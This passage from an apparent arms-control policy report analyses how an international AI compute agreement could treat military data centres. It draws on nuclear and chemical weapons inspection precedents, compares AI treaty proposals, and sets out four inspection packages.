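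Such a panel would probably work better for companies than for armed forces. Retired engineers could judge whether a training method was already common knowledge, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let a foreigner decide whether an intelligence file should be secret. For military work, the agreement would have to rely on the sealed test, or on counting the hours if the ministry refused even that.

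## When the same rules for all still discriminate

A defence ministry with 300 chips could refuse every test described so far and still show that it had not completed a run at the threshold, because 300 chips supply only about 650,000 chip-hours in 90 days. A ministry with 100,000 chips could not show this if it refused the same tests, and it might call that discrimination. The smaller ministry might say the same about a clause that let every state close a tenth of its chips to inspectors.

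### What counts as discrimination

An inspection regime discriminates when it gives some parties lighter duties or more freedom than others, and no difference relevant to the agreement's purpose explains why. It can discriminate by status, in effect or in application.

The text of the NPT itself discriminates by status, because it requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

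A rule discriminates in effect when the same wording burdens some parties more than others. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, limits yearly inspections of a country's lower-risk chemical plants to three plus 5% of the plants it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants can receive four inspections, or one for every five plants. A country with 1,000 could receive 53 under the formula, but the maximum reduces this to 20, or one for every 50 plants. The rule names no country, and it saves money and limits the burden on industry, but a plant in the country with 20 may be ten times as likely to be inspected.

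Discrimination in application happens when states or inspectors follow the same rule more strictly in some places than in others. In the 1980s, American inspectors refused to identify Soviet missiles by their outside markings and insisted on measuring them. Smithson reports in *Still Rudderless* that a decade later, American officials let chemical weapons inspectors tag only three munitions in each U.S. storage magazine, even where a magazine held two different agents. The inspectors had to rely on the markings to identify the rest.

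Unequal treatment can also be justified. Inspectors would visit a country with a hundred large data centres more often than a country with two, just as the IAEA spends more time in Japan than in Ireland. One way to check whether the difference comes from a country's activity rather than its status is to ask whether the extra visits would move with the data centres if the two countries exchanged them.

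This check doesn't detect discrimination in effect, because the chemical inspection ceiling would follow the plants too. Detecting that kind of discrimination requires asking whether the burden rises with the risk that the agreement is meant to reduce. Under the ceiling, each plant's chance of a visit falls as the industry grows.

### Three states and two rules

Suppose three states have joined the reference agreement. State A has a million H100-class chips, State B has 300,000 and State C has 3,000. Negotiators are considering two rules for military exclusions. Under one, each state may close 10% of its chips to inspectors. Under the other, each may close 1,000 chips. The chip formula gives the amount of training each state could hide in 90 days:

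| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips closed under the 10% rule | 100,000 | 30,000 | 300 |
| Hidden training, in FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| Hidden runs at the threshold | 31 | 9 | None |
| Chips closed under the equal cap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the state's chips | 0.1% | 0.3% | 33% |
| Hidden training, in FLOP | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
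| Hidden runs at the threshold | None | None | None |

Under the 10% rule, all three states open the same share of their chips to inspection, but the agreement gives C no assurance about A's closed chips, while A learns nearly everything about C. C would need more than two and a half years to complete a training run at the threshold with its 300 closed chips, so the exclusion protects its secrets but gives it no useful freedom to train. B also has reason to object, since A may hide more than three times as many chips as B can. If A keeps buying chips faster than B, that gap will widen even if the agreement stays the same.

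The equal cap leaves every party equally uncertain about the others, which suits an agreement meant to give warning. It doesn't rule out a threshold run, which a thousand H100-class chips could finish in 289 days and a thousand of the newer chips in 116.

State A will reply that it has larger legitimate defence needs. It may have more soldiers, more bases and more intelligence to translate, and a limit of 1,000 chips could force it to show inspectors most of its military computing while C shows them little or nothing. This objection is serious, but a state that needs more computing doesn't necessarily need more secret computing, and A could move some logistics or weather forecasting to open sites. The number of chips a country owns is also a poor measure of the threats it faces. C might have a hostile neighbour and a better reason for secrecy than A.

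The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. The argument was that American and British fleets had to cover more than one ocean. Japan accepted the ratio, but many of its naval officers resented it. In the 1930s Japan demanded an equal upper limit for all three countries, failed to get it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Resentment was only part of the reason, because Japan had by then seized Manchuria and wanted a bigger fleet for its own plans, but the ratio gave the treaty's opponents something to campaign against.

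Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that people will pay to avoid an unfair deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Responders commonly reject about half of the offers that would give them less than a fifth of the money. This evidence is only suggestive for governments, which have more at stake than students in an experiment and more people to consult.

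A compromise would let each state close 1,000 chips without explanation and put any other military chips under managed access. If A has 50,000 military chips, the 1,000 closed ones supply 2.2 million chip-hours in 90 days and the other 49,000 supply 106 million. To keep its unexplained total below the 6.9 million that a threshold run takes, A would have to document about 101 million of the 106 million, or 95%. The defence hall in the earlier example had to document only 60%. A's generals would call this intolerable, and they might be right that no large military could accept it. But the difference would be justified, because it would follow from A's greater ability to hide a run, which is the risk the agreement addresses.

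### Five questions about an exclusion

A negotiator who wants to know whether an exclusion favours the strongest parties can ask five things about it:

1. May every party invoke it? If only some may, it discriminates by status.
2. Who can benefit in practice? A right to close military data centres is worth nothing to a state that has none.
3. Who decides whether a site qualifies? A state that judges its own claims can apply a common standard more generously to itself.
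4. Must the state give substitute evidence? If not, the other parties bear the whole cost of its secrecy.
5. Does the exclusion expire or shrink? A permanent exclusion that grows with a country's stock of chips can turn a temporary lead into a lasting privilege.

Three clauses from the earlier sections give quite different answers:

| Clause | Who may invoke it | Who benefits most | Who decides | Evidence required instead | When it ends |
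|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1.b of the US nuclear protocol | The United States | The United States | The US agency concerned | None | No fixed date |
| Restricted sites under the test-ban treaty | Any inspected state | States with secret sites in the search area | The inspected state | Every reasonable effort by other means | With the inspection |
| The WTO security clause | Any member | Large economies, whose restrictions hurt others most | The member, subject to partial review | A good-faith explanation | When the conditions for using it no longer hold |

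Diplomats focus mostly on the question about invocation because anyone can answer it by reading the text, but it is probably the least informative of the five for AI. A clause that let any party close any site it considered sensitive would pass this test, yet be worse than Article 1.b for every other purpose.

If an international board reviews exclusions, who decides also depends on who sits on the board. Wasil and colleagues point out that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the full membership elects the other 22, taking geography into account. An AI board with the same structure would give the states inspected most a good deal of influence over the inspectors, but they might not join without it.

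### India and the nuclear treaties

India took part in the talks that produced the NPT and then refused to sign it. It objected that the treaty banned new nuclear powers without requiring the existing five to disarm on any timetable, and that only countries without the bomb had to accept inspection. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who was advising the prime minister and soon became foreign minister himself, called the system "nuclear apartheid."

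India had reasons to stay out besides unfairness, so its refusal is not clear evidence that unfairness reduces participation. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. A government that wanted to keep its nuclear options open would have refused a fair ban too.

India's record on other treaties helps a little to separate the two explanations. It joined the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which applied to everyone, and later the Biological Weapons Convention. On 3 September 1996, it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a legal text in the database Indian Kanoon describes as "universal, multilateral and non-discriminatory". A week later, India voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the United Nations.

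The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions by any party, whatever its status, but India objected to the effect of this uniform rule. It argued that countries with a long history of testing could go on improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, while others would lose the chance to catch up. A country with few advanced chips could make the same argument about a uniform compute threshold if the leading countries had trained their best models before the agreement began.

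According to Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001), India declared a chemical weapons stockpile under the treaty after years of denying that it had one, and met the first deadline for destroying it. So a state that had refused unequal inspections accepted equal ones, even though it had to reveal its weapons and start destroying them. But chemical weapons mattered much less to India's security than nuclear weapons did, which could also explain its choices. At most, this shows that India's complaints about fairness predicted which treaties it would join.

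Most other countries joined despite their complaints. The NPT has 191 parties by the usual count, more than almost any other arms control treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Pakistan said for years that it would sign if India did, which suggests that it cared more about its rivalry with India than about the treaty's two classes of state.

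### Reciprocity in South America, and a protocol for some

Argentina and Brazil also refused to join the NPT for decades, calling it discriminatory. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they created a joint agency in which Brazilians inspect Argentine nuclear sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. They accepted full IAEA inspection alongside it, and joined the NPT only afterwards, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Reciprocity wasn't the only cause, since better relations and a wish for foreign technology also contributed, but the case is still among the best historical evidence that a reciprocal arrangement can bring in a country that has rejected an unequal one.

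When the Additional Protocol was negotiated in 1996 and 1997, countries that could not get equal obligations asked the nuclear powers to commit to some of its measures. Egypt wanted the text to call for "universal and non-discriminatory" application, and Brazil objected to letting some states choose their duties, but the nuclear powers would not accept the whole protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a solution that the chairman called "a certain degree of parallelism." Each of the five nuclear powers would tell the IAEA's board which measures it would accept, and the board would take those statements into account when approving the protocol. Japan and Germany said this was very important to them. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the board could not have reached a consensus without the five states' commitments.

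The other countries therefore insisted that the privileged states accept some duties, even if they were not equal. India had objected to unequal duties for thirty years and did not want those in the protocol extended to itself. With support from Pakistan and Cuba, it repeatedly told the committee that the protocol should not apply to countries outside the NPT.

VERTIC's *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011) reports that 55 of the 62 non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities had signed the protocol by March 2011. Brazil, Egypt and Syria had said they did not intend to sign. VERTIC attributes such refusals partly to politics and partly to misunderstandings about what inspectors could demand. It adds that some Brazilian officials seemed not to understand managed access.

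Brazil itself gave a different explanation in its 2008 National Defence Strategy, stating that it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. Egypt tied its refusal to Israel's remaining outside the NPT. Both governments may have had other motives, but they named unequal obligations as their reason, and they did withhold access from inspectors. Few countries refused, but Brazil enriches uranium and is one of the countries where broader access would be most informative.

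### Fuel for Australian submarines

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched enough to be used in bombs. Australia would become the first non-nuclear-weapon state to hold such fuel for its navy. Inspectors can't examine a submarine's reactor in the normal way without learning about its design.

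The standard IAEA agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states has a provision for this problem. The NPT forbids these states to make nuclear weapons but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear energy, and some European governments had wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of normal inspection for a permitted military use. The state must first make clear that it won't use the material for weapons. It then agrees with the IAEA on timing and reporting, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, which is a precedent for making a defence ministry declare how many chips it has closed to inspectors. Inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use.

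Paragraph 14 does fairly well on the five questions. Any non-nuclear-weapon state with a standard agreement may invoke it, the agency takes part in the arrangement, the state must report how much material is involved, and the exemption ends when the military use ends. It does poorly on the question of who benefits, because very few countries can build or buy a nuclear submarine. No state had used the clause before Australia began discussing it with the agency.

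China has objected since 2021. It argues that the clause was never meant to cover a nuclear-weapon state transferring weapons-grade material to another country, and that the three partners are applying a double standard. It also argues that all IAEA members should settle the question, instead of leaving it to Australia and the agency's staff. In 2022 it proposed a critical resolution at the agency's annual conference but withdrew it. Australia replies that the NPT permits naval reactors. It says it will receive the fuel in sealed power units and will not enrich or reprocess uranium for them.

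China's position is partly strategic. The Australian submarines are meant largely to deter it, and it owes the IAEA no reports on its own nuclear submarines. But countries with less at stake have also paid attention to the complaint. Indonesia, for example, warned in 2022 about the risks of naval fuel and asked for closer monitoring, without trying to block the project.

AUKUS has drawn protests, but so far no country has left the NPT or stopped inspections because of it. The more likely harm is that other countries will seek similar exemptions. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, opened talks with the IAEA on its own arrangement in 2022. In November 2025 the United States said it had approved South Korea's plan to build such submarines. Both countries had wanted them long before AUKUS, so they aren't simply copying Australia. But the terms Australia gets will be the starting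 point for the next applicant, so an exemption that looks safe for one trusted country has to be judged by how it would work if ten countries had it.

### The American exemptions from chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no party the right to refuse a challenge inspection. The United States ratified it in April 1997. In October 1998 Congress passed the law that put it into effect, with three exemptions that appear nowhere in the treaty:

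- The president may refuse an inspection of any facility that "may pose a threat" to national security interests.
- Nobody may send a sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- Fewer American chemical plants have to declare their activities and accept routine visits, according to Tucker.

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president refuse an inspection. This power extends beyond military sites and challenge inspections, and the president need not give a reason or offer substitute evidence. The preceding section makes it unlawful for anyone to obstruct an inspection, so a company that turned inspectors away would break American law. A president who did so would break only the treaty.

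The Congressional Research Service (2002) explained that Congress meant to protect national security and companies' secrets. Supporters of the convention feared that other countries would adopt similar provisions and weaken it. Before the law passed, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that the power to refuse directly contradicted the duty the United States had accepted.

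The American rule on samples affects who can trust the result. Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*. The host keeps one, the inspectors use two on the spot, and they set aside five in case they need further analysis. Those go to at least two independent laboratories. Under the American rule, all these laboratories would have to be in the United States, so a rival that distrusted the American government would have to accept analysis done on American territory. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it let each state insist that the computer used for checking be on its own territory.

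The statute also lets the owner of a private site refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason," an obstacle that the convention's critics discussed less. For a challenge inspection, the government must then show a judge probable cause to believe a violation has occurred, the standard for a criminal search. Most large American data centres are also private. China's government could probably open a company's building to inspectors more quickly, so the same treaty deadline might be much harder for the United States to meet.

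India copied the American power to refuse inspections within two years, so the prediction that other countries would follow was right at least once. Section 4 of *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets India's central government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection against the country's national security or economic interests. The Indian law covers fewer facilities than the American one, which applies to any facility, but it allows broader grounds for refusal, because economic interests alone are enough. Tucker says that Russia had also begun steps to duplicate the American provisions, but he doesn't describe those steps.

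No president has used the power to refuse a challenge inspection, because no government has ever requested one. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, reports that inspections related to chemical weapons took place on schedule. The copying seems to have changed India's powers of refusal without having much effect on what it refused. Tucker was concerned that having such powers would leave Washington in a weak position to criticise a country such as Iran if it blocked an inspection on security grounds.

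A simpler failure, the late US declaration of its chemical industry, did more visible damage. The declaration was due soon after the convention took effect in 1997, but the United States did not make it until May 2000. Until then, inspectors could not make routine visits to American plants, so European companies received a disproportionate share of them. Smithson reported in 1999 that Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections at home until Washington declared its plants. Tucker says the European states did refuse further inspections that year. He adds that Iran and others that were late with their declarations could cite the American example.

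This is the clearest case here of unfairness reducing compliance. The rules were the same for everyone, but when one large state did not follow them, its competitors stopped cooperating. Their refusal was conditional, which made it useful as pressure. The European complaint was about the missing declarations, so the exemptions were not to blame for the refusal.

Participation kept growing throughout. The convention had 125 members in 1999 and 143 by early 2001, and it has 193 today. Many of the new members had no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, so joining required little of them and made it easier for them to trade in chemicals. The American example did affect how existing members behaved. Tucker describes hosts restricting inspectors' access to plants and records, and requiring them to hand over copies of their notebooks and computer files before leaving. He also says that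 six countries, including China, India and Russia, argued that a state had to try every form of consultation before requesting a challenge inspection, although the convention does not require this.

Tucker suggested that President George W. Bush could promise not to use the power to refuse while in office. This would take less political effort than repealing the law, but the promise would expire when he left office. An AI agreement could deal with the problem earlier by requiring each party to submit its implementing law to the others before any exchange of declarations.

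### What states without frontier laboratories ask for

Governments outside the United States and China have said a great deal about unequal AI rules, but mostly about access to the technology. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, met with China in Havana in September 2023 and issued a declaration rejecting technological monopolies and other practices that hold back developing countries. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 concentrates on building skills, data and computing capacity in Africa.

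India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power and talent are scarcest. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and made "democratizing AI resources" one of its themes. In a July 2025 statement, the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to develop and use the technology.

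China presents itself as an ally in this cause. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI," and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which passed with more than 140 co-sponsors. The language serves China's interest in ending American chip controls. But China is a frontier state, and it would be one of the two countries that benefited most from an exclusion that grew with the number of chips a country owned.

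The United States has already briefly tried AI rules based on countries' status. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which also covered model weights, divided countries into three groups for sales of advanced chips. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most of the world, including India and Poland, faced limits. The European Commission said it was concerned because the rule treated some EU members worse than others. One reason the Trump administration gave for rescinding the rule was that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Chipmakers had also lobbied hard against the rule, so the complaint about status may not have been decisive.

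None of these documents takes a position on military exclusions from AI inspections, but they suggest that a country like State C would care less about how many of its 3,000 chips inspectors could see than about whether joining would get it more chips, training and a say in the rules. The IAEA and the OPCW already offer their members help with peaceful nuclear and chemical work, which Wasil and colleagues see as a way to encourage countries to join. Such benefits could make an unequal agreement worth accepting, though they would not give C any better information about A.

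The states that ask for equality have so far not challenged the strongest states over military computing. China's 2024 resolution covers only the non-military domain, as does the American-led resolution that the General Assembly adopted a few months earlier. If an inspection agreement used the same boundary, every country would have an equal right to close its military computers to inspectors. With no limit on the number of military computers, State A could hide even more than under the 10% rule.

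## What published AI treaty proposals exempt, and how their terms compare

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, was one of the earliest detailed proposals for international AI rules, and it excluded military AI. It proposed an organisation that would certify governments whose AI regulation met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips. Excluding military AI did the plan little harm, because armies mostly don't sell abroad and so trade penalties would have little effect on them.

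Diplomats have since kept civilian AI and autonomous weapons separate. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* traces United Nations debate on autonomous weapons back to 2013 and discusses a recent setback for a binding treaty on them. Even if adopted, such a treaty would govern what weapons do, not how armies train the models behind them. A large training run for an air force therefore falls under neither the civilian rules nor the weapons rules.

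### Armies, sites and secrets in the later proposals

Trager and one of his 2023 co-authors, Ben Harack, dropped the civilian restriction in their 2025 report on verification. Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may one day have to cover even highly secret uses of AI, so any verification method has to work without exposing those secrets.

Harack and colleagues' findings suggest a different line, between data centres and devices. They are fairly hopeful about rules on data-centre computing, but they rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and still only "limited" after five years of serious work. The reference agreement could exclude weapons and still cover the military data centres where frontier models would be trained, since that training doesn't happen on devices such as drones. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure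 away from sensitive sites where possible, whereas the US Army has offered land on its bases to commercial data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to check an agreement but leave its terms to negotiators. They list "military limits" among the rules that states could check, so they don't exempt militaries entirely. They describe six layers of checks, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide evidence largely independent of the others.

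The proposals would keep model secrets from inspectors, but they treat refusals to cooperate more strictly than the chemical weapons rules do. If a state refused, other states could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach.

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The November 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter than the reference agreement. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the reference threshold, and requires approval for any run above 10^22. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and move it into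 a declared facility. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 would by themselves fall just outside that rule.

The draft does not exempt military compute. It lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto them. For training runs that need approval, the developer must show inspectors all the training code and data, and both an American and a Chinese inspector must approve in writing at the site. A US Army laboratory would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train a medium-sized model. Inspectors may not take storage devices away, but the technical body can demand copies of the model.

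Article VII makes a concession to armed forces by allowing "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive facilities, with more automated checks instead. The accompanying notes acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that different treatment could hurt the agreement if others consider it unfair. But the article also requires owners to switch off a set of chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about them. This gives owners a strong reason to cooperate, though a defence ministry would probably want this requirement removed before any other.

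MIRI's draft also protects the two leading states in a way its notes don't discuss. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, while other parties could not. MIRI modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. By the test of status, the draft's rule on challenge inspections discriminates more than its clause on sensitive facilities.

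In their inspection model from Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't mention military compute or model secrets, and they leave the rules on access to later work. They rely first on a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and "voluntary telemetry", readings that operators choose to send and that a military site would presumably withhold.

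Two law professors published the most recent proposal on the website Just Security in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) holds that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Both arguments are hard to reconcile with a self-judging exclusion. If restraint is rational only when it is mutual, a state needs to know about its rival's military laboratories too, and such an exclusion would keep independent auditors out of them.

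An exclusion does more damage to an agreement when the threshold is lower. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, 320 H100-class chips could complete a forbidden run in 90 days, so even a tiny closed site would undo the ban. At the reference threshold, a forbidden run would take 3,200 chips over the same period. A government that wants a low threshold therefore can't also have a large exclusion.

### Four packages under the reference agreement

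The proposals and precedents suggest four packages of terms for military sites, which can all be compared using the United States and China as an example. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Suppose China has a million H100-class chips, the United States has 16 million, and each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies hold 2% of them. That gives 320,000 American military chips and 20,000 Chinese ones. The totals and the 2% are invented. The cap in the second package is 10,000 chips for each country.

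| | Self-judging exclusion | Closed list with a cap | Managed access everywhere | Devices, no human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold runs the US could hide in 90 days | About 100, more if it closes more chips | 3 | None, if it documents 99% of military chip-hours | None if the devices work, about 100 if they fail |
| Threshold runs China could hide in 90 days | About 6, more if it closes more chips | 3 | None, if it documents 84% | None if the devices work, about 6 if they fail |
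| Who may invoke it | Either party | Either party | Either party | Either party |
| Who benefits most | The United States | China, which keeps half its military chips closed, against 3% | The smaller military, which has less to document | Probably the state whose companies design the chips |
| Who decides | The inspected state | Both, when they agree the list | The host, within the treaty's rules | The state picks the sites, the devices give the answer |
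| Evidence required instead | None | A count of chips at the gate | A substitute for whatever the host covers | Device readings |
| When it ends | Never | When both revise the list | When the inspectors leave | No fixed date |

All four give the same answer to the question of who may invoke them, so formal uniformity can't distinguish between them.

#### A self-judging exclusion of all military compute

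This package lets both governments keep almost all their secrets. Neither would learn about the other's military runs, and China would miss more because the United States has much more to hide. Either government could also widen the exclusion by giving a commercial laboratory a defence contract and calling its cluster military. The package requires no new technology, and officials could draft it quickly by copying Article 1.b of the American nuclear protocol.

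Critics will say that this leaves an agreement in name only, because anyone planning a secret run would do it at an excluded site. Supporters can reply that commercial laboratories train the most capable models known today, including the ones the PLA adapts, so warning of commercial runs still covers most of the runs that matter. That reply is good in 2026, but it would fail once either government started its own frontier project, and the agreement would give that government a reason to put the project on a military base.

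Two changes would reduce the package's weaknesses without giving inspectors more access. First, the clause could keep inspectors out but leave the duty to declare in place. A secret military run would then be a violation, and the whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft cover people who report violations. If the clause made the run lawful, there would be no violation to report. Second, the parties could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in the treaties they studied, all bilateral, and the United States has agreed to this kind of clause before.

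#### A closed list of sites with a chip cap

If each side could keep up to 10,000 H100-class chips closed to inspection, it could hide three threshold runs in 90 days, or one run at the estimated 2026 frontier in about 15 months. The cap would burden the United States more, since it would have to open 310,000 of its 320,000 military chips to inspection or do without them, while China would have to do the same with 10,000. Both would also have to tell a rival where their closed sites are. They could do so in confidence, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the 1991 START treaty. MIRI's draft cites that treaty's classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for strategic weapons. Confidential disclosure wouldn't help an agency whose site is secret even from most of its own government.

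The technology for this package mostly exists. Inspectors know how to watch a gate, and MIRI's draft defines the cap's unit, one H100-equivalent, as 990 trillion operations a second at a stated precision. Inspectors still lack a trustworthy starting count and a way to find chips at sites that aren't on the list. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An unlisted site with 3,200 chips falls in the uncertain part of that range.

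A chip cap that both militaries would accept could still allow the training runs the agreement is supposed to reveal. One answer is to set the cap and the reporting threshold together. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25, a run at the threshold on 10,000 chips would take 289 days. Each side would get less warning about smaller runs, including commercial ones, but a closed site with that many chips could no longer complete a declarable run within a few months. Negotiators who can't agree on a smaller cap may find it easier to agree on a higher threshold, although a government worried about the capabilities of today's smaller models would lose the oversight it wanted.

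#### Managed access everywhere

Under this approach, no site is closed to inspectors, and the host must make up for anything it keeps secret by providing other evidence. To keep its unexplained total below the 6.9 million chip-hours of a threshold run, the United States would have to document 99% of its military chip-hours in every 90-day period, and China 84%. Both requirements are demanding, and the American one may be impossible, because more than 1% of a large intelligence agency's work could easily be too secret to describe to a Chinese inspector in any form.

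It also needs inspectors, who may be hard to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate on those terms would lose its best staff to the companies they had been inspecting. Because a run can start and finish between two visits, the records have to be reliable when no inspector is present, so this package needs some of the same meters and sealed logs as the one without human entry.

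Under START, American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's strategic weapons sites in the first few years, though those sites were about as secret as any. That history counts against the objection, which most officials would raise, that no intelligence agency will admit a rival's inspectors. But an inspector could count missiles without learning how they would be used, whereas an intelligence agency's computers are sensitive because of what they are doing. The precedent therefore supports counting military chips much better than it supports asking what they are used for. The two governments might well accept managed access for the count and refuse it for the job records.

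#### No human entry, with devices instead

This resembles an extreme version of what Article VII of MIRI's draft offers sensitive facilities. Nobody would enter the military site, and devices inside would report whether its chips took part in an undeclared run. Governments would not have to admit inspectors, but their most secret buildings would have to contain equipment that a rival had examined or partly designed. The methods listed in the draft include a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips. No general staff would want foreigners to be able to shut down its computers during a crisis, so the devices would have to be limited to reporting.

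A more basic difficulty is that a meter measures only the chips it is attached to. With no inspectors inside, the state could run a second, unmetered cluster in the next room. Inspectors could control what goes in without entering the site, by fitting and testing a meter on every server at the gate. Together with a limit on the power supply, this would probably work for a new site. At an existing site, the military would have to bring its chips out to be fitted or permit one supervised visit, and the package was meant to avoid such visits.

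Most of the equipment has not been built yet. Baker and colleagues list as open problems how to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design, how to show from network traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner claimed, and how to make enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed. Relying on earlier estimates, MIRI allows two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that would withstand a competent state secretly trying to cheat, and perhaps one or two more to retrofit existing chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others test protections for model weights in a government facility. They could also use the facility to test inspection devices against people who are good at defeating them.

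A simpler device would be a chip that can't train models. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause on training new models, enforced by producing "inference-only" chips instead of ordinary AI chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips restrict operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be impractical for training a new frontier model. The reference agreement includes no pause, but its parties could use these chips at closed sites alone. Inspectors would then check only the type of chip at the gate, and the army could run any workload the chips allow inside. The drawback is that armies want to adapt models to secret data, which is a form of training. They would have to do that on a small, capped number of ordinary chips.

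### Can a weak first agreement be tightened later?

Much of the case for the self-judging exclusion rests on the hope that it would be temporary. The most detailed version of this hope is MIRI's hypothetical six-stage path, which begins with joint declarations. In the second stage, the United States and China confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of data centres and notify each other before major training runs. This stage is roughly the reference agreement without inspectors. The third stage adds limits and tested verification, and the fourth brings the full treaty. IFP similarly wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures before anyone has agreed to them.

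Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union did develop this way. The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other national intelligence, while START, signed in 1991, provided for inspectors at missile bases. START probably depended on the practice both sides had gained under the earlier agreements in counting weapons and arguing about the counts.

Daley emphasises that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, the one category that required intrusive inspection. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. By the time a comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996, better seismology had largely removed the technical reason for the exemption, but that ban is still not in force. MIRI reasonably cites the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with what states can verify, but the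 treaty also shows that states may not go on to restrict what they first left out.

Nuclear safeguards offer evidence for both sides. A 1997 protocol gave the IAEA much broader access to states it already inspected, but the United States accepted it with a national-security exclusion that Congress later turned into a prohibition.

These cases can be reconciled if governments find it easier to add inspections where a treaty is silent than to give up a right to refuse them. SALT didn't provide for inspectors at missile bases, but it didn't grant anyone a right to keep them out either. An exclusion in an AI treaty would give defence ministries that legal right, and they would build data centres and sign contracts that relied on it. With so few cases this is only a hypothesis, and the end of the Cold War explains a good deal of START's success. But it suggests that if the two governments can't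 agree on military sites at first, they would do better to postpone the subject openly, with a date for returning to it, than to write a permanent exclusion.

Delay matters more with AI than it did with missiles. Researchers at MIRI think that large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet but may be built as governments recognise the stakes. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, if a treaty capped chips at 10,000 and the cap stayed the same for three years, those chips could then do what took 270,000 when the parties signed, even if chips got no faster.

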